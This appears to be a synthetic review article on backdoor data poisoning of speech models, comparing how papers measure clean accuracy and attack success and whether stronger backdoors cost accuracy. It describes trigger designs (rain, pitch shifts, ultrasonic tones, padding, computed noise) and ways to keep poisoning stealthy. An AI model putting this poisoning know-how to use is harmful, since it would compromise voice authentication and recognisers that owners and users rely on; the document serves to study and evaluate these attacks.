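# Clean accuracy and attack success in backdoor poisoning of speech models

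## How backdoors are planted in speech models and how they are scored

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary input, but when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. In a speech model, the trigger is either an added sound, such as background rain or a tone too high to hear, or a change to the existing sound, such as a shift in pitch or speed.

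Backdoor poisoning came to speech from computer vision. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg introduced it for neural networks in 2017 with BadNets. A small sticker on a stop sign made their network read it as a speed-limit sign. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2023) traces the first attempts on speech to methods borrowed from images. One group stamped a visual pattern onto the spectrogram, a chart of a sound's frequencies over time, but such a pattern is hard to reproduce by playing sound aloud. Researchers later designed triggers specifically for sound.

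Researchers judge these attacks by clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test recordings that the model gets right, and attack success rate, the share of triggered test recordings that the model gives the target label. They disagree about whether raising attack success must lower clean accuracy. The differences are often only a percentage point or two, so it matters how each measure is calculated.

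### Poisoning a keyword recogniser

Most attackers in the literature use data poisoning, which means they tamper with some of the training recordings and leave the rest of the process alone. Speech datasets are easy to poison because developers often crowdsource them, so any contributor can submit tampered recordings.

Xin and colleagues tested backdoor poisoning on a keyword recogniser, a model that picks one word from a short list. They used 22,384 recordings of ten words from Speech Commands, a public collection of short spoken words, and chose the sound of rain as a trigger. If the target label were "stop", for example, the attacker would poison a recording of "yes" by adding the rain's waveform to it and labelling the result "stop". At a poisoning rate of 5%, about 1,000 such recordings go into the training set.

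The owner, unaware of this, trains the network as usual. The network takes in a numerical summary of each recording's frequencies, and training adjusts its weights to reduce errors over the whole set, including the rainy recordings. Those recordings contain many different words but share the rain and the label "stop", so the easiest way to fit them is to link the rain to the label. After training, the convolutional network in the experiment had a clean accuracy of 92.24%, against 92.82% for the same network trained on untouched data, and it assigned 99.22% of rainy recordings to the target word. A recurrent network's clean accuracy fell further, from 92.94% to 90.78%, and its attack success rate was 97.74%.

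Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, write the training problem as a sum of two parts. Let *f* be the model, *L* the penalty for a wrong answer, *T*(*x*) the recording *x* with the trigger added, and *t* the target label. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f(T(x)),\, t)$$

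where *y* is the correct label. The first sum rewards clean accuracy and the second rewards the backdoor. One set of weights has to serve both, and the dispute is about whether, and when, it can do so without loss.

The rain attack is a label-flipping attack because the attacker also changes the labels of the altered recordings to the target label. Anyone who listens to a rainy "yes" labeled "stop" can tell that the label is wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only recordings that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels. This is harder to spot but usually requires more poisoned recordings. Xin and colleagues exceeded 90% attack success on both networks by flipping labels at a poisoning rate of 2%. To pass 90% with correct labels, they needed a rate of about 5% for the convolutional network and a higher rate for the recurrent one.

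Wen and colleagues' definition also covers an attacker with access to the training process, such as a company that trains models for others. Such an attacker can tune the trigger and the model together, so results from this setting are little evidence of what someone who can only contribute bad recordings could do.

### Tasks and models

Keyword recognition is the simplest task that researchers have attacked. In speaker identification, the model decides which of a fixed set of known speakers is talking. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) calls this a one-to-many task, and in its closed form the model cannot answer "none of these". Speaker verification is a one-to-one task in which someone claims an identity and the system compares their voice with a reference that the claimed person recorded at enrolment. That person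 was usually absent from the training data. Transcription turns speech into text. Some studies attack emotion recognition, which works like keyword recognition but with labels such as "angry" or "happy" instead of keywords.

The models differ in how they process sound. A convolutional network slides small learned filters over a map of frequency against time, much as an image model does over a photograph. A recurrent network processes the sound in order and keeps a running memory of what came before. The usual kind is the long short-term memory (LSTM) network.

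Three architectures recur in speaker recognition research, and Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked all three in *GDBACK*. The x-vector network processes short stretches of acoustic features and pools statistics over the whole utterance into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. ECAPA-TDNN also gives more weight to the more useful feature channels and combines features from several time scales. RawNet3 computes its embedding from the raw waveform instead of hand-designed features.

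Self-supervised speech encoders, such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, first train on large amounts of unlabelled speech. A developer then fine-tunes them for a task on a much smaller labelled set. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, encodes the audio and generates text from it token by token. Audio language models join an audio encoder to a large language model, so one system can transcribe a recording, estimate the speaker's age or answer a question about it.

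### The three basic rates

For any task with a fixed list of answers the definitions are short:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{untriggered test recordings the model gets right}}{\text{all untriggered test recordings}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered test recordings that yield the target label}}{\text{triggered test recordings counted}}$$

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{training recordings the attacker has altered}}{\text{all training recordings}}$$

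Many papers call clean accuracy "benign accuracy". They usually abbreviate attack success rate as "ASR", which in speech research also stands for automatic speech recognition. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of audio language models, avoids the clash by using "attack effectiveness rate" instead.

Papers compute the poisoning rate on different bases. Xiong and colleagues replace original recordings with altered ones, while Xin and colleagues add altered copies and keep the originals. With 20,000 originals and 1,000 altered recordings, the altered share is 5% when replacing and 4.8% when adding, a difference that hardly matters. With 20,000 altered recordings, the share is 100% when replacing and 50% when adding, and only the second model is trained on any clean examples. Clean-label studies often give the rate within the target class alone, as Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) do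 in *FlowMur*. If there are ten equal classes, half of one class is 5% of the whole training set. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the number of poisoned recordings instead of a percentage.

Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate means much alone. If the attacker's target is "stop", a model that answers "stop" to everything has a 100% attack success rate, but its clean accuracy on ten equally common words is 10%, so nobody would deploy it. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (Huang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) reports results close to this extreme when every recording in a ten-emotion English dataset was poisoned. All four encoders exceeded 90% attack success, while clean accuracy fell to between 22% and 29%.

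The opposite failure is a model with good clean accuracy and no working backdoor. Xin and colleagues also tested a 21 kHz tone as a trigger on the keyword task. Recordings with 16,000 samples per second can hold frequencies only up to 8 kHz, so most of the tone disappeared. The recurrent network kept a clean accuracy of 89.54%, but its attack success rate was 2.45%.

Clean accuracy also needs a baseline. An accuracy of 75% might be very poor, or it might be the best the architecture can manage on hard recordings, so careful studies train a second, unpoisoned model on the same data and report the difference. Small differences may be due to chance. On 1,000 test recordings, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points from the choice of recordings alone, and the randomness of training adds to that. Xiong and colleagues' backdoored x-vector model scored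 78.27% on VoxCeleb1, a set of interview recordings, while its clean counterpart scored 76.73%. That gap probably reflects variation between training runs rather than any benefit from poisoning, and a drop of 1.5 points in another experiment could have the same cause. Huang and colleagues reduced the effect of this variation by training each model three times from different random starts and averaging the results.

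Attack success rate also varies for incidental reasons. When Xiong and colleagues changed only the target speaker, it ranged from 95.57% to 99.70% across five speakers.

### Which recordings to count

The definition of attack success rate above doesn't specify which triggered recordings to count. Some test recordings already belong to the target class. If "stop" is the target and someone says "stop" with rain in the background, the answer "stop" is correct and doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

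Suppose a test set has 1,000 recordings in ten equal classes, and a model with no backdoor is 90% accurate, ignores the trigger and spreads its errors evenly. It correctly labels 90 of the 100 recordings in the target class. It mislabels 90 of the other 900, and because those errors are spread evenly over nine wrong labels, 10 of them receive the target label. The model therefore assigns the target label to 100 recordings in total.

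An unattacked model has an attack success rate of 10% when every recording is counted, because it classifies 100 of the 1,000 recordings as the target class. Excluding the 100 recordings that belong to that class lowers the rate to about 1%, or 10 out of 900.

With *K* equal classes and accuracy *a*, the first convention gives 1/*K* whatever the accuracy, and the second gives (1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1). For a model that is 90% accurate:

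| Number of classes | Counting every recording | Leaving out the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| 251 | 0.4% | 0.04% |

Published papers differ on whether the attack success rate includes recordings that already belong to the target class. Xiong and colleagues leave out the target speaker's recordings, so their rate counts only answers that the trigger changed. With 251 speakers, including those recordings would make almost no difference. Huang and colleagues count every test recording, and one of their datasets, of Arabic speech, has only three emotions. If the three are equally common, an unpoisoned model would have an attack success rate of about 33% on that dataset.

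Xin and colleagues define the attack success rate over triggered recordings, without mentioning the target class. They almost certainly excluded recordings of the target word, because they report a rate of only 2.45% for the ultrasonic tone, and a ten-word recogniser as accurate as theirs would label roughly a tenth of all recordings as any given word.

A reader can convert one convention into the other. If the classes are equal and every triggered recording from the target class still yields the target label, then

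$$\text{rate over all recordings} = \frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) \times \text{rate without the target class}$$

The correction is small for strong attacks (with ten classes, the difference between 99% and 99.1%) but matters for weak ones. Huang and colleagues' lowest result at a poisoning rate of 60% is 37.5%, for WavLM on a Mandarin dataset with six emotions. On these assumptions, the trigger redirected only 25% of the recordings it could have redirected.

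### Tasks without a single accuracy figure

A verification system computes a similarity score between the new voice and the enrolled one, rather than choosing from a list. The score typically comes from the angle between the two voices' embeddings, and the system accepts the claim if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. At an equal error rate of 12%, the system accepts 12% of impostors and rejects 12% of genuine claims. A lower rate is better, so damage from poisoning appears as a rise in the equal error rate on untriggered speech.

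In verification, attack success is the share of triggered impostor attempts that the system accepts. It depends on the acceptance threshold, which *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) sets using only untriggered attempts. Here too, an unpoisoned model can have an attack success rate above zero. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) reports equal error rate and attack success for both unpoisoned and poisoned models. Its unpoisoned x-vector systems had attack success rates of 0.0% and 0.8% on two datasets, while those using the d-vector, an older embedding network, had rates of 2.5% and 4.0%.

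For transcription the standard measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

If a speaker says "turn off the kitchen light" and the model writes "turn on the kitchen lights please", the transcript has two substitutions and one insertion. Dividing these three errors by the five words spoken gives a word error rate of 60%. The rate can exceed 100% when a model inserts many extra words. Attack success needs a separate rule because a transcript can partly match what the attacker wanted. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* requires an exact match with the attacker's phrase.

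Researchers also use word error rate to check that speech remains intelligible after a trigger is added. Xiong and colleagues ran triggered recordings through an unpoisoned Whisper model, and the rate rose from 6.48% on the original speech to 6.73% with the trigger. This increase reflects the damage the trigger does to the recording, not the clean accuracy of the backdoored model.

The false activation rate is the share of untriggered recordings on which the backdoor fires anyway. Papers seldom report it under that name, but Xiong and colleagues give a similar figure. They played 1,000 untriggered recordings of other speakers to a backdoored ECAPA-TDNN model, which identified two of them (0.20%) as the target speaker. Those two may be ordinary mistakes rather than backdoor activations. The unpoisoned ten-word recogniser in the worked example misclassifies about 1% of other words as the target,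 so a false activation rate is only informative next to the same figure for a clean model. When an attack plants several triggers, each with its own target speaker, a recording with one trigger can also yield the target belonging to another. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* measures this as trigger confusion, the share of triggered recordings on which it happens.

Everyday sounds used as triggers complicate the definition of a false activation. Xin and colleagues count it as an advantage that rain and birdsong can activate the backdoor without anyone playing a sound. A model with a rain trigger would have a low false activation rate and high clean accuracy on a test set recorded indoors, but its owner would see it fail whenever it rained. Strictly, those failures are not false activations, because the trigger is present, but the owner would be unable to tell the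 difference.

### Criteria beyond the two main numbers

An attack can do well on both clean accuracy and attack success rate and still be useless in practice, for example because everyone in the room can hear the trigger. Yan, Lan and Yan (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems*, a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition that later appeared in ACM Computing Surveys, therefore proposed a set of evaluation criteria and used it to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of published methods. The same three researchers, with two colleagues, applied criteria of this kind in *FlowMur* later that year. Their comparison there covers:

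- what the attacker must know: whether the attack needs access to the target model, and whether recordings from the target class are enough;
- stealthiness: whether the labels stay correct, whether the trigger is inaudible, and whether listeners in a test fail to notice it;
- practicality: whether the trigger works at any point in the recording, and whether it still works when a loudspeaker plays it in a room;
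- resistance to defences.

Lan and colleagues compared four earlier attacks and found that only one kept its labels correct and none had put its trigger to a listening test. They ran such a test on their own attack, and participants judged 68% of the poisoned recordings to be clean, compared with 78.4% of the untouched ones. The attack's success rate was above 95% in most of their digital tests. With a loudspeaker or a person speaking one metre from the microphone, it was above 80% in a quiet setting and above 60% in a noisy one. A paper that reports only the digital result will therefore make the attack look stronger than it would be in an ordinary room.

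Clean accuracy also depends on background noise. When Xiong and colleagues added loud background music to their test recordings, attack success fell only from 99.7% to 97.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.7%. The music caused the drop, since the model's weights had not changed. Comparing clean accuracy from a quiet test with attack success from a noisy one would hide this drop.

Researchers also measure how the trigger changes the speech. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* uses a standard speech-quality score, the word error rate from a separate transcriber, and the share of altered recordings that a speaker verification system still accepts as the same voice. Wen and colleagues summarize all these measures as three requirements for a good attack: the backdoored model should perform close to the original on clean input, the attack should have a high success rate with few poisoned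 recordings, and the trigger should escape notice.

These demands can conflict, because a fainter trigger is often a weaker one. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), whose measures are designed for images, recommends that every evaluation report the attacker's assumed powers and the poisoning rate alongside clean accuracy and attack success rate. It also advises against calling an attack stealthy and successful, without qualification, when it leaves little trace but seldom works. In the keyword experiment, for example, no listener could have heard the 21 kHz tone, but it worked about one time in forty on the recurrent network.

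## The case that a stronger backdoor costs clean accuracy

The argument for a trade-off starts with the number of recordings an attacker has to alter. According to *EmoAttack* (2024), which uses a change of emotional tone as its trigger, attack success typically approaches 100% only as the number of poisoned recordings grows. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *SPBA*, say that an attack with many poisoned recordings is less stealthy. A drop in clean accuracy is one sign that can reveal it.

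Training minimises the combined penalty on clean and poisoned recordings, so when an attacker replaces recordings with altered ones, the poisoning rate sets how much each kind counts. Ordinary speech makes up 99% of the training material at a poisoning rate of 1% and 40% at a rate of 60%. At 100%, nothing in training rewards a right answer on ordinary speech. Each altered recording of "yes" leaves the model with one fewer correct example of how people say the word, and in a label-flipping attack, training also penalises the model for answering "yes" to that recording. Yao and colleagues treat the normal task and the backdoor as two separate training tasks and use an algorithm to balance them.

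If this is right, clean accuracy should fall steadily as the poisoning rate rises, and it should fall further on hard tasks than on easy ones, because a model needs more correct examples to learn a hard task.

### Keyword recognition at low poisoning rates

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave an early explicit statement of the trade-off in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*. They attacked keyword recognisers with two triggers that alter the voice itself. For the first, they raised the pitch of the whole recording by five semitones and placed a short high-pitched sound beside its loudest stretch, where the speech masks it from listeners. For the second, they used voice conversion, which keeps the words but replaces the speaker's voice with another person's, and that person's voice is the trigger.

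They tested both triggers on four networks: an LSTM, the convolutional network ResNet-18, and two newer transformer-based networks, KWT and EAT. They used 23,726 recordings of ten words from Speech Commands, and then 64,721 recordings of thirty words. The poisoning rate was 1%, the target label was "left", and each result is an average of three runs. Attack success exceeded 90% in every case.

Both triggers lowered clean accuracy only slightly. On ten words, the average loss across the four networks was 0.20 percentage points with the pitch trigger and 0.21 with voice conversion. On thirty words, the averages were 0.43 and 0.53. The largest single loss was 0.92 points, for KWT with voice conversion on thirty words. The unpoisoned networks averaged 93.4% on both sets, so it isn't clear that thirty words were harder for them, or that the larger losses there support the prediction about harder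 tasks.

Cai and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate between 0.5% and 2% on the ten-word task. Attack success rose with the rate, and clean accuracy fell "to some extent", which they called a trade-off. They concluded that attackers should choose a rate to suit their needs. They plotted this sweep without giving the numbers in a table, but two shorter papers give figures for earlier versions of the same triggers: *VSVC* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) for voice conversion and *PBSM* (2022), by the same five authors, for pitch. Both use about 23,700 recordings of ten words, so 50 to 500 poisoned recordings correspond to rates of about 0.2% to 2%. Averaged over the networks in each paper, clean accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

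| Trigger | 50 poisoned | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion (four networks) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Ultrasonic pulse (same four networks) | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Pitch (three networks) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Voice conversion fits this view, and the ultrasonic pulse, which both papers used for comparison, nearly does. The pitch trigger doesn't, because clean accuracy changed by 0.65 points with 50 poisoned recordings and the change was no larger with 300. All these changes are tiny. The test set held about 2,370 recordings, so the rise from 0.16 to 0.73 points means going from about 4 recordings to about 17. The papers also report the size of each change but not its direction, so the figures probably include some random variation between training runs, even though each is an average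 of five runs.

The LSTM results in *VSVC* suggest that, with voice conversion, most of the loss in clean accuracy came after attack success had almost stopped rising. Attack success was already about 92% at 50 poisoned recordings and close to 100% at 150. Clean accuracy had changed by only 0.11 points at 100 recordings, but by 0.78 at 500. An attacker who stopped at 150 recordings would therefore have avoided much of the loss.

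In a 2023 experiment, Cai and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate far above 2%, to 15%, because the backdoor was harder to learn. They trained ResNet-18 to classify each triggered recording as the next word on the list, instead of classifying them all as "left". Averaged over the ten words, attack success was 90.7% with the pitch trigger and 90.6% with voice conversion. Clean accuracy was 95.6% for the unpoisoned network, 95.4% with the pitch trigger and 94.0% with voice conversion. For voice conversion, the loss of 1.5 points is well above the 0.18 points that the same network lost at 1% poisoning, which is consistent with the view that a stronger backdoor lowers clean accuracy. For the pitch trigger, the loss was 0.20 points at 15% and 0.26 at 1%, so the higher rate did not visibly increase it.

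### Emotion recognition at high poisoning rates

Huang and colleagues tested a much wider range of rates in their 2026 study of emotion recognition, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. Their trigger was a quiet snippet of synthetic speech, a tenth as long as the average recording, which they mixed in near the end. They labeled every altered recording "angry". They fine-tuned four self-supervised speech encoders (WavLM, wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and UniSpeech-SAT) on four datasets and averaged three runs at each setting.

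Across the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset, the unpoisoned models averaged 86.99% clean accuracy. The backdoored models averaged 84.63% over poisoning rates up to 60%, a loss of 2.36 points. Clean accuracy fell most for data2vec on the JL Corpus, a set of acted English speech, from 77.1% to 67.6%.

At a poisoning rate of 60%, attack success averaged 78.3% for UniSpeech-SAT, 78.2% for wav2vec 2.0, 77.0% for data2vec and 63.4% for WavLM. These are low figures for so much poison, given that the keyword attacks passed 90% at a rate of 1%. The datasets differed more than the encoders did:

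| Dataset | Emotions | Average loss of clean accuracy, rates up to 60% | Attack success at 60% | Attack success without recordings that were already angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD (Arabic) | 3 | 0.05 points | 96.0% | about 91% |
| CASIA (Mandarin) | 6 | 1.98 points | 47.2% | about 37% |
| CaFE (French) | 7 | 2.83 points | 75.0% | about 71% |
| JL Corpus (English) | 10 | 4.60 points | 78.7% | about 76% |

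The attack success figures in the fourth column are averages of the results that Huang and colleagues list for each encoder. Their text gives higher dataset averages (53.1% for CASIA, for example), which don't match that list.

The last column is an estimate because Huang and colleagues include recordings that were already angry in the attack success rate. This matters a great deal for ANAD, whose classes are very unequal in size. Ismaiel, Alhalangy and colleagues (2024) count 741 angry recordings, 505 happy and 137 surprised in *Deep Learning, Ensemble and Supervised Machine Learning for Arabic Speech Emotion Recognition*. An accurate model with no backdoor would therefore have an attack success rate of about 54% on ANAD, compared with 33% if the three classes were equal. The estimates for the other datasets assume equal classes, and all four estimates assume that the model still classifies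 angry recordings as angry when the trigger is added.

One of the paper's examples casts doubt on that last assumption. For wav2vec 2.0 on CaFE, the unpoisoned model labelled about 81.4% of triggered recordings correctly, averaged over the seven emotions, so the trigger alone did little. The backdoored model labelled about 2.0% correctly. If the backdoor had made the model label every triggered recording "angry", it would have been right on all the angry recordings, and the average would have been at least 14%. In this example, the trigger seems to have disrupted the model's answers more than it steered them to the target.

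Huang and colleagues describe the effect of the poisoning rate in most detail for the JL Corpus. Attack success with wav2vec 2.0 passed roughly 80% at a poisoning rate of about 40%, and data2vec reached a similar level at about 50%. UniSpeech-SAT needed a slightly higher rate, and WavLM the highest. Clean accuracy stayed fairly stable at low and moderate rates, then dropped sharply, to between 22% and 29% at a rate of 100%. Huang and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between an attack's strength and its stealth.

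The direction of the change supports the view, but the decline isn't steady. The collapse at 100% poisoning is also weak evidence about realistic attacks, whether or not wrong labels cause it, because at that rate the training data contains no correctly labeled ordinary speech. Clean accuracy should have been even lower. A model trained only on the label "angry" would always give that answer, and on ten equally common emotions it would be right 10% of the time. Either the classes were unequal or the training differed from the description.

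### Are the losses larger on harder tasks?

The four emotion datasets appear to support the second prediction, since the loss was largest on the JL Corpus and almost zero on ANAD. Independent evidence suggests that the JL Corpus is hard. James, Tian and Watson (2018), in *An Open Source Emotional Speech Corpus for Human Robot Interaction Applications*, asked 120 people to identify its emotions, and they were right about 70% of the time on its five primary emotions and about 40% on its five secondary ones.

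ANAD is much easier. It consists of 1,384 one-second pieces cut from eight talk-show calls (Klaylat, Osman and colleagues, *Arabic Natural Audio Dataset*, 2018), so pieces of the same call can end up in both the training and test sets. Ismaiel and colleagues reached 97.40% accuracy on it with a small network.

Dataset size may also matter. CaFE has only 936 recordings from 12 speakers, according to *VowelPrompt* (2026), another study of emotion recognition. At a poisoning rate of 60%, at most 374 recordings could have stayed unaltered, or about 53 for each emotion. With so few, it is plausible that each one lost would lower clean accuracy. The small dataset also makes the accuracy measurement imprecise, because if a tenth of CaFE were set aside for testing, each recording would account for about one percentage point.

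The comparison between ANAD and the JL Corpus is also uneven because poisoning mislabelled a smaller share of ANAD. Huang and colleagues chose the recordings to poison at random and labelled them all "angry". On ANAD, more than half of those recordings were angry already, so their labels stayed correct. At a poisoning rate of 60%, about 28% of ANAD's training recordings would carry a wrong label, against 54% on the JL Corpus if its ten emotions are equally common. This gap, rather than how easy ANAD is, may account for some of the difference in accuracy loss.

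### Stronger attacks that cost less

The view that a stronger backdoor lowers clean accuracy is most convincing when the trigger and the method stay the same and only the poisoning rate changes. Comparisons between different attacks support it less. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the strongest attack that Cai and colleagues tested in 2023 was DABA, an older method that uses everyday sounds such as music. Its attack success was above 99% on every network, and it also caused the largest average loss of clean accuracy, at 1.1 points on ten words and 2.0 on thirty. That result fits the view, but a later comparison doesn't. When Yao and colleagues ran DABA on their own keyword recognisers, it had the lowest average attack success of the methods they compared, at 92.9%, and still caused the largest loss of clean accuracy, at 4.1 points.

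Yao and colleagues also found a way to improve attack success and clean accuracy together. With ordinary training, they needed 750 to 900 poisoned recordings to plant three triggers in each keyword recogniser. Attack success averaged 97.9%, and clean accuracy changed by an average of 1.6 points. With their balancing algorithm, 300 to 360 recordings were enough, attack success rose to 99.6%, and the change in clean accuracy shrank to 0.6 points. This fits the idea that fewer altered recordings do less damage. It also means that the damage that comes with a given attack success rate isn't fixed, at least for an attacker who controls the training process.

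An attacker who can only alter data may get a similar benefit by choosing which recordings to alter. *Ouroboros* (2026) reports attacks on speech enhancement, the task of removing noise from recordings, where a speech-quality score takes the place of clean accuracy. After testing poisoning rates from 2% to 12%, it uses 10% as a rate that keeps the harm to normal function acceptable, and compares ways of choosing the recordings. On a model called CMGAN, poisoning recordings at random gave 76.33% attack success and lowered the quality score by 0.92%. Poisoning the noisiest recordings gave 91.87% and lowered the score by 1.58%, while poisoning the least noisy ones gave 99.39% and lowered it by only 0.26%, so the strongest attack again did the least harm to quality. On a second model, SEMamba, the attack also did best on both measures when it spared the noisy recordings. An enhancement model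 probably learns the most from noisy recordings, so losing them does more harm to its normal function, as the argument about lost lessons would suggest.

The keyword experiments of Xin and colleagues show even more clearly that the loss of clean accuracy is separate from the attack's strength. When they raised the poisoning rate with the rain trigger, clean accuracy fluctuated only slightly. At a 5% poisoning rate, the 21 kHz tone lowered clean accuracy the most of their five triggers on both keyword networks, yet it hardly worked as an attack. Clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points on the recurrent network and by 1.9 points on the convolutional network, where the attack success rate was only 14.58%. The whistle of a person or device lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points on the recurrent network and not at all on the convolutional network, with attack success above 99.9% on both.

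## The case that a backdoor can cost almost no clean accuracy

Those who think a good backdoor barely lowers clean accuracy can explain why the 21 kHz tone that Xin and colleagues tried lowered it and still failed as a trigger. Most of the tone was missing, so the network had almost nothing to distinguish the wrongly labelled words from ordinary speech. A network that can detect the trigger can learn a separate rule for recordings that contain it, instead of treating them as badly labelled speech.

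Speech makes up a small part of all the sounds a recording could hold. If the trigger never occurs in that part, the owner's rule (answer with the word spoken) and the attacker's rule (answer "stop" when the trigger is present) give the same answer for every ordinary recording. A network with enough adjustable weights can then follow both rules, and both sums in the training penalty can fall close to zero together. This argument doesn't need formal results on spare capacity. Any loss of clean accuracy must come from a trigger that the network can't distinguish from ordinary speech, or from more poisoned recordings than the backdoor needs.

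Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, came close to an ideal test of this. They also used a 21 kHz tone on Speech Commands, but first converted the recordings from 16,000 to 44,100 samples per second, which allowed the files to hold the tone. The originals contained nothing above 8 kHz, so the tone did not overlap with any of the original sound. With 80 poisoned recordings, 0.59% of the training set, clean accuracy on ten words went from 90.13% to 90.14% on a small convolutional network and from 95.71% to 95.85% on a larger one. Both networks reached nearly 100% attack success with 200 poisoned recordings, even when the tone lasted a fiftieth of a second.

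Xin and colleagues also made their rain trigger longer or louder without adding poisoned recordings. As they did so, attack success rose from around 90% to nearly 100%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

### Triggers from 2023 to 2025

For their FlowMur attack, Lan and colleagues computed a trigger instead of choosing one from a sound library. They adjusted a burst of faint noise until a substitute model, trained partly on other words, reliably gave the target label. They then poisoned 70% of the target word's recordings, or about 7% of a ten-word training set, without changing any labels.

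A whistle trigger at the same poisoning rate had 36.2% attack success when it always came at the same point in the recording and 56.7% when its position varied, compared with 99.8% for the computed noise. The noise was the strongest attack, but it did not visibly reduce clean accuracy, which was 97.24% with the noise and 97.15% without poisoning. Clean accuracy was 97.00% with the whistle in a fixed position and 97.11% with it in varying positions.

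Further tests of the attack covered every pairing of four substitute and four target models, on both English and Persian keywords. Clean accuracy rose in 12 of the 32 tests and fell in 20. The average loss was 0.09 percentage points and the largest was 0.69. Attack success varied more, and dropped to 78.3% in one Persian test with a recurrent target network.

*Evil Operation* (2023), the paper that introduced the PaddingBack attack, argues that a network can learn both the normal task and the backdoor. It compares poisoning to data augmentation, in which developers train on altered copies of their recordings to make a model more robust. The analogy is incomplete because an augmented copy keeps its correct label. Augmentation shows that networks cope well with altered speech, but not that they can learn a contradictory label without losing clean accuracy.

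PaddingBack's trigger is less than 0.04 seconds of padding at the end of a recording. One version adds digital silence, and the other, called wrap padding, repeats a piece of the recording. At a poisoning rate of 10%, silence changed clean accuracy by +0.10 to −0.32 points across two speaker identification models and two datasets. Wrap padding lowered it by 0.16 to 0.64 points and did worse than silence in all four cases. This fits the argument about unused sounds, since repeated speech is closer to ordinary speech than exact zeros are. However, differences this small could also be chance.

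*Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder case, slowing recordings to 0.8 times their original speed, which is closer to how people sometimes speak. Simple slowing also lowers the pitch, while a second version keeps the pitch and so sounds more natural. Simple slowing worked well at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, but the version that kept the pitch needed 1.5%. Being closer to ordinary speech made the backdoor harder to plant, but did not clearly make it more damaging to clean accuracy.

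The figures below are for a convolutional keyword recogniser and for speaker identification on VoxCeleb1.

| Trigger | Task or model | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed noise (2023) | 10 English keywords | about 7% | 97.15% | 97.24% | 99.83% |
| Computed noise (2023) | 8 Persian keywords | about 9% | 97.80% | 97.75% | 98.29% |
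| Padding with silence (2023) | RawNet3 | 10% | 91.54% | 91.49% | 99.44% |
| Padding with silence (2023) | ECAPA-TDNN | 10% | 94.69% | 94.37% | 99.87% |
| Slower playback (2025) | RawNet3 | 0.6% | 91.74% | 91.26% | 99.40% |
| Slower playback (2025) | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.6% | 94.49% | 94.41% | 99.27% |
| Slower, same pitch (2025) | RawNet3 | 2% | 91.74% | 91.63% | 99.49% |
| Slower, same pitch (2025) | ECAPA-TDNN | 2% | 94.49% | 94.37% | 99.64% |

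Because clean accuracy is an average over all speakers, it would barely drop if the speed-triggered backdoor also fired on a few people who naturally talk slowly.

### Several backdoors in one model

A single backdoor only requires the network to detect that something unusual is present. With several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target label, the network must also distinguish between the triggers. The attacker must either poison more recordings in total or use fewer examples per trigger. If backdoors barely reduce clean accuracy because the network has spare capacity, using several should exhaust that capacity and lower clean accuracy.

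*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* reports the largest such test. The triggers were everyday clicks, such as those of pens and keyboards, and each had a different target speaker. The model, an ECAPA-TDNN network, identified 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2 with a clean accuracy of 92.17% before poisoning. One series of models was trained with clicks at a fixed volume and another with clicks at varying volumes.

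| Triggers | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, fixed volume | Clean accuracy, varying volume | Average attack success, fixed volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85% | 92.14% | 92.13% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 4.04% | 92.08% | 91.98% | 83.7% |
| 10 | 8.15% | 91.96% | 91.76% | 72.3% |
| 20 | 16.63% | 91.56% | 91.33% | 75.4% |
| 50 | 16.63% | 91.05% | 91.11% | 66.0% |

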